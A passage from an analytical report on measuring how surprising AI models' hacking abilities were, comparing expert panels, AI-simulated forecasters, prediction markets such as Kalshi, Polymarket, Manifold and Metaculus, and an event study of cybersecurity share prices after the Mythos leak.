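Getting estimates from nine experts for one attack type took a lot of work, so Murray and colleagues also used language models to simulate security experts. The simulated experts closely matched the human ones on probabilities, but they tended to give much lower estimates for quantities and predicted less total risk, and the gap grew as the benchmark tasks became harder. They were also more certain than the humans, especially about the strongest AI. Simulated experts would be a poor tool for measuring surprise, because if their ranges are too narrow, an outcome that human experts had considered possible will look like a shock.

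AI models have become good forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a difference that was not statistically significant. In the second quarter of 2025, they had led by 20 points.

Hindsight could affect such a model's answer if it were asked in December 2026 what a security expert would have predicted in March. A model trained after April will have information about Mythos Preview in its training data, and telling it to ignore that information would probably work no better than it did on Fischhoff's students. The training data may also reveal the outcome indirectly, for example through later articles that treat the old GPT-4 experiments as early warnings. The model could give a convincing answer of 15%, but nobody could check how much of that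 came from evidence available in March.

A model whose training ended before the event is a better choice, as long as it can't search the web and nobody picks the prompt after seeing which one gives the most interesting answer. Its forecast would show what a reader of the public evidence could have predicted. That helps us judge whether a human forecast was reasonable, but it isn't evidence of what people believed.

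Recording AI models' forecasts before the next event would avoid the problem of hindsight and cost much less than paying 21 people $700 each. But the AI systems that match professional forecasters have done so on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists conditional questions, which ask what would happen if some other event occurred, among the remaining challenges. Most of Halstead and Righetti's questions about worms were conditional, as were all of Murray and colleagues' questions about benchmark scores.

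## Prediction markets, forecasting platforms and share prices

An expert panel's answers are collected over weeks, but a market price can change at any minute, so in principle it shows what traders believed just before an announcement and how far the news changed their minds. That record barely exists for AI hacking, because few people used the main platforms before April 2026 to forecast what models would be able to do, and much of the later betting was on release dates.

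### Reading a price as a probability

On a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum, usually $1, if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Someone who thinks the event has a 40% chance expects to profit by buying below 40 cents or selling above 40 cents. Trading therefore pushes the price towards a rough average of traders' beliefs, weighted by how much money they are willing to risk. A price of 25 cents means that traders as a group put the chance at about 25%.

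In practice, a contract's price gives only a rough probability. On 1 September 2026, the last trade in a contract on the American exchange Kalshi implied a 25% chance that Anthropic would release Mythos to the public before 2027. Hari (2026) points out in *Anthropic Mythos Release Date Odds* that this trade was for only 38 contracts, which cost less than $10. The best offer to buy was 15 cents and the best offer to sell was 24 cents, so any probability from 15% to 24% was a fair reading.

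Contracts on unlikely outcomes also tend to stay overpriced. By Hari's figures, a trader who bet against the release had to risk about 86 cents for four months to gain 14 cents after fees. Someone who thought the release had a 12% chance would expect a profit of only 2 cents and might not bet, leaving the price unchanged.

When an event happens, its surprisal can be calculated from the market price just before it. Another Kalshi contract was on whether Anthropic would release a new Mythos-class model before November. It stood at 89 cents when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September, so the release carried less than 0.2 bits of surprise. When news only makes an event more or less likely, the size of the price movement measures the surprise. Only the unexpected part of the news moves the price, because traders who expected a rise tomorrow would have bought today.

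This measures surprise relative to the day before. If a price climbs from 5 cents to 95 in small steps over a year, no single day shows much surprise, but the outcome would still greatly surprise anyone who relied on the first price.

### Real money, play money and pooled forecasts

Kalshi and Polymarket take real money, while Manifold mainly uses play money. Metaculus has no trading. People submit probabilities, which the site scores and combines. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape* (2024) explains that one of its combined forecasts gives more weight to people with accurate records. A trader who knows something can move a market by betting more, while a confident forecaster has only limited influence on a pooled forecast. But pooling still works when nobody wants to take the other side of a bet.

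The Cybench question from AI Digest's survey also appeared on the forecasting platform Metaculus and the prediction market Manifold. In Metaculus' *What will be the best score on Cybench by December 31st 2025?* (2024), the median forecast from eight forecasters was a score of 70%, with the middle half of the forecast between 59% and 80%. Manifold's *What will be the best score on Cybench by December 31st 2025?*, which briefly ran with cash prizes, attracted seven traders. When Manifold ended its cash markets in February 2025, prices implied a 62% chance of a score of 75% or higher.

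The result was 82%, so both groups came closer than the survey's median of 62%. With so few people, that could easily be luck. The Manifold traders also spread their bets widely, giving a 19% chance to a perfect score and a 12% chance to a score below 50%.

A later copy of the forecast on Metaculus has nine forecasters and an estimate of 82.6%. People could revise their answers until the end of December 2025, weeks after Opus 4.5 came out, so the estimate may not reflect foresight.

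### Forecasts of ability before April 2026

Missing dates also make the forecasts of OpenAI's risk rating hard to use. Only eight people answered the Metaculus version of the AI Digest survey's question about a "medium" rating, *Will an AI system be reported by OpenAI as of December 31st*. Ten people gave a 90% chance in a copy of the question on Metaculus for a Harvard student group, but some of them may have answered after Deep Research reached that level.

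The most useful forecast of the higher ratings came from the only person to answer Metaculus' *When will OpenAI first report that an AI system has achieved* (2025), which opened in July 2025. That person expected "High" on 20 April 2026 and "Critical" on 23 April 2027. Blockchain News' *OpenAI Announces Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) dates the first "High" rating to 5 February 2026, about two and a half months earlier than forecast. GPT-6 Astra reached "Critical" when it was unveiled in September, more than seven months earlier than forecast. The forecaster had allowed a year between the two levels, but OpenAI's models took seven months. One person's guess doesn't show what any group believed, but like most of the forecasts from 2025, it expected slower progress than occurred.

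By contrast, one group's March 2026 forecasts of general AI ability were too high. Seven forecasters in Metaculus' *Virginia AI Security Initiative* predicted that the best score on Epoch AI's general index would be 164 by the end of April. It was 159, a difference of about four months' progress at the index's recent pace. The community's forecasts for a programming benchmark and a mathematics benchmark were also too high.

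Those forecasts closed on 31 March, five days after the Mythos leak, and some of the group may have expected the new model to appear on the index, but it never received a general score. If Claude Fable 5's score of 162.5 is a fair substitute, the group overestimated the best model by only 1.5 points. With or without that substitution, the group did not underestimate general progress in the month Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

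Metaculus' *When will 80% accuracy be achieved on Cybench* attracted only one forecaster and produced no usable estimate. AI benchmark questions can draw more people, since 143 forecast a set of benchmarks on Metaculus for September 2026 that included mathematics and computer use.

Manifold had more traders but less precise questions. Its market *Which High-risk threshold as defined by OpenAI will be reached first* let users bet on which of several dangerous abilities an AI would reach first. In July 2025, the 47 traders' prices implied a 15% chance that the first would be developing exploits against well-protected targets without human help, and a 4% chance that it would be carrying out an attack from a detailed plan. On 19 April 2026, twelve days after the Mythos announcement, Manifold still listed the same prices.

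Traders who took the announcement seriously should have moved at least one of those numbers. The most likely explanation is that hardly anyone was trading, so the lack of movement doesn't show that people were unsurprised. The 15% is also hard to interpret. A trader who was sure that AI would soon write such exploits could still bet against that option if they expected models to become dangerously persuasive first. The market's creator would choose the winning option, and commenters disagreed about what some of the thresholds meant.

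The price rose in Manifold's *Will an AI agent autonomously discover and report a novel security vulnerability*. To count, the vulnerability had to receive a number in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities by the end of 2026. The creator first put the chance at about 55% and later bet on "yes" at 49%, and by April the price was 90%. A rule change may explain part of the rise. In February the creator decided that a blog post documenting the AI's role would be enough, even if a human filed the official report. The creator also said the bet was about "attribution norms more than capability".

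### Why forecasts of harm don't measure ability

Much larger crowds forecast the damage that AI hacking would do. On a now-closed forecasting site run by the research organisation RAND, 67 people answered RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025). To count, the attack had to disrupt critical infrastructure in one of 19 large countries before 1 July 2026. The final forecast was a 4% chance, and no such attack occurred.

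The answer could be yes only if a state's hackers wanted to cause disruption, made substantial use of AI and got past the defences. A government or an established company then had to attribute the attack to them. Spying didn't count unless it disrupted operations. Mythos Preview could therefore have been ten times better at writing exploits without changing the answer, particularly as Anthropic had restricted access to it. An attack using much weaker AI could also have qualified, because using AI to write phishing messages counted.

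The 4% was the last figure before the question closed, when little time remained for an attack, so it doesn't show what the crowd expected in December or April. The 67 forecasters made 327 forecasts over six months, or about five each, and some of the forecasts in the final average were probably out of date.

Earlier crowds were also right that great harm was unlikely. In Metaculus' *Will a major cyberattack, virus, worm, etc. that uses LLMs* (2023), 132 people gave a final chance of 0.4% for an attack before 2025. In *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B in a G20 country* (dschwarz and will_aldred, 2023), 84 people settled on about 1%. Neither event happened. These results suggest that forecasters didn't expect catastrophe, but they don't show what forecasters thought models could do.

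Even a large crowd may be less reliable on cyber questions with numerical answers. Lawfare reports that Metaculus forecasts on five such questions were about 50% less accurate than the site's usual numerical forecasts, though five is a small sample.

### Markets that opened after the leak

Manifold's *Which of the following will be true about the rumored “Claude Mythos”?* (2026) let traders bet on the leaked model's name, price and score on a programming test, but not on its hacking ability.

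Traders bet money on when Claude Mythos would be released to the public. In mid-May, Polymarket's *Claude Mythos released by…?* (2026) gave an 11% chance of a public release by 30 June. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, and the contract for that date reached 100%, with $1.21 million traded, according to Polymarket's *Will Claude Mythos be released on June 10?*. An event with an 11% chance carries 3.2 bits of surprise. But Kalshi's June contracts on a public Mythos release all resolved to "no".

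The rules probably explain the difference. Polymarket's *Will a Claude Mythos model be released by June 22, 2026?* counted any model that Anthropic described as "Mythos-class", while Kalshi required a model called Mythos. Traders could correctly predict what Anthropic would do and still lose money by misreading a definition. The dispute was only about Anthropic's decision to sell a model whose abilities it had already described.

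Manifold's *Stephen Casper* (2026) addressed hacking ability more directly, giving a 90% chance that a system comparable to Mythos at hacking would be widely available by the end of 2026. But an AI wrote the rules, which rely on expert consensus to determine which systems are "comparable". The rules are also unclear about whether a model counts if its developer's safeguards stop customers from using its full hacking ability.

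None of these markets was about completing a cyber range or writing exploits at a stated success rate, so their price movements do not measure surprise at Mythos Preview's exploits in April or at Zero Energy in December.

### Share prices after the Mythos leak

Shares in security companies trade in far larger amounts, and they fell on Friday 27 March, the day after Fortune reported the leak. The Global X Cybersecurity ETF, a fund that holds shares in many security companies, lost 4.5% and closed at its lowest level since November 2023, according to Bloomberg figures cited in VPNCentral's *Cybersecurity stocks slide after report*.

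It was a bad day for most shares. WTOP's *How major US stock indexes fared Friday 3/27/2026* (2026) puts the fall in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, at 1.7%. The exchange operator CME Group attributed the losses to incidents in the Strait of Hormuz and fears about energy supplies and inflation. An event study tries to separate the effect of one piece of news from general movements like these:

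abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

The return is the percentage change in price. An analyst estimates α and β from a period before the event, often several months of daily prices. α is the share's average daily drift, usually close to zero, and β is how strongly the share moves with the market. A share with a β of 1.3 typically falls 1.3% when the market falls 1%.

The table shows results for two plausible values of β, with α assumed to be zero. The CrowdStrike figure comes from CNBC, as repeated by MEXC, and the other two come from Bloomberg.

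| | Actual return | Abnormal return if β = 1 | Abnormal return if β = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global X Cybersecurity ETF | −4.5% | −2.8% | −2.3% |
| CrowdStrike | about −6% | −4.3% | −3.8% |
| Cloudflare | −3.4% | −1.7% | −1.2% |

So the wider market accounts for between a third and a half of the fund's fall. An analyst can judge the rest, called the abnormal return, by comparing it with the fund's abnormal returns on ordinary days. If those have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, a move of at least 2.8 points in either direction would happen by chance on about one day in 16, and a move of at least 2.3 points on about one day in eight. The leak is a plausible cause, especially since so many security companies fell more than the market, but one day's prices aren't enough to prove it.

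TradingPedia's *UBS Flags Cybersecurity Pullback as Entry Point Despite AI Attack Fears* (2026) reports that a similar iShares fund had recovered its losses by 3 April, before Anthropic announced the model.

### Why a fall is about profits

A security company's share price depends on the profits investors expect, and a better hacking AI could raise or lower those profits. Customers might buy more protection, or they might replace their security software with AI. Suppose the first would raise the company's value by 10% and the second would cut it by 20%. If the leak made each 20 percentage points more likely, the first would add 2% to the share price and the second would subtract 4%, for a net fall of 2%. If both effects were 10%, they would cancel out and the price wouldn't move, even if the model had astonished investors.

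A fall in CrowdStrike's share price in February supports this reading. Anthropic had released Claude Code Security, which helps developers find and fix flaws in their own code. On the first full trading day afterwards, CrowdStrike's shares fell around 11%, according to CSIS's *AI-Driven Code Analysis*, nearly twice their loss after the Mythos leak. These figures aren't adjusted for moves in the wider market, but investors seem to have feared a defensive product from a new competitor at least as much as a powerful tool for attackers.

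Written comments from banks are better evidence of what the financial world expected of the model itself. Hargreaves Lansdown's *US cybersecurity stocks slide as Anthropic accidentally leaks details* reports that, on the day of the fall, the investment bank Berenberg predicted "incremental advances" in reasoning, coding and cybersecurity. Berenberg underestimated Mythos Preview's ability to write exploits, but it gave no number, so the size of the error can't be measured.

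Reactions to the April announcement were mixed. An article on Webull said the announcement had turned the threat to security companies into an opportunity. CRN's *Software, Cybersecurity Stocks Drop Despite Anthropic AI Collaboration* reported another fall in share prices, even though CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks were among Anthropic's partners. Investors then revised their view of profits, and by 21 May the Global X fund had gained 26% in the month, its best month since it began in 2019 (Webull, 2026). BNN Bloomberg's *CrowdStrike shares fall as 'Mythos moment' fails to cheer investors* (2026) reports that CrowdStrike fell 7% in June because its forecasts disappointed investors, even though Mythos had increased demand for security software.

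*When AI Speaks, Do Cyber Stocks Listen?* (Privette, 2026) found that shares in 13 large security companies were up 64.4% for the year by 2 November, two months after GPT-6 Astra came out. If the March fall proved that AI was better at hacking than investors had expected, then by the same reasoning this rise would prove that it was worse.
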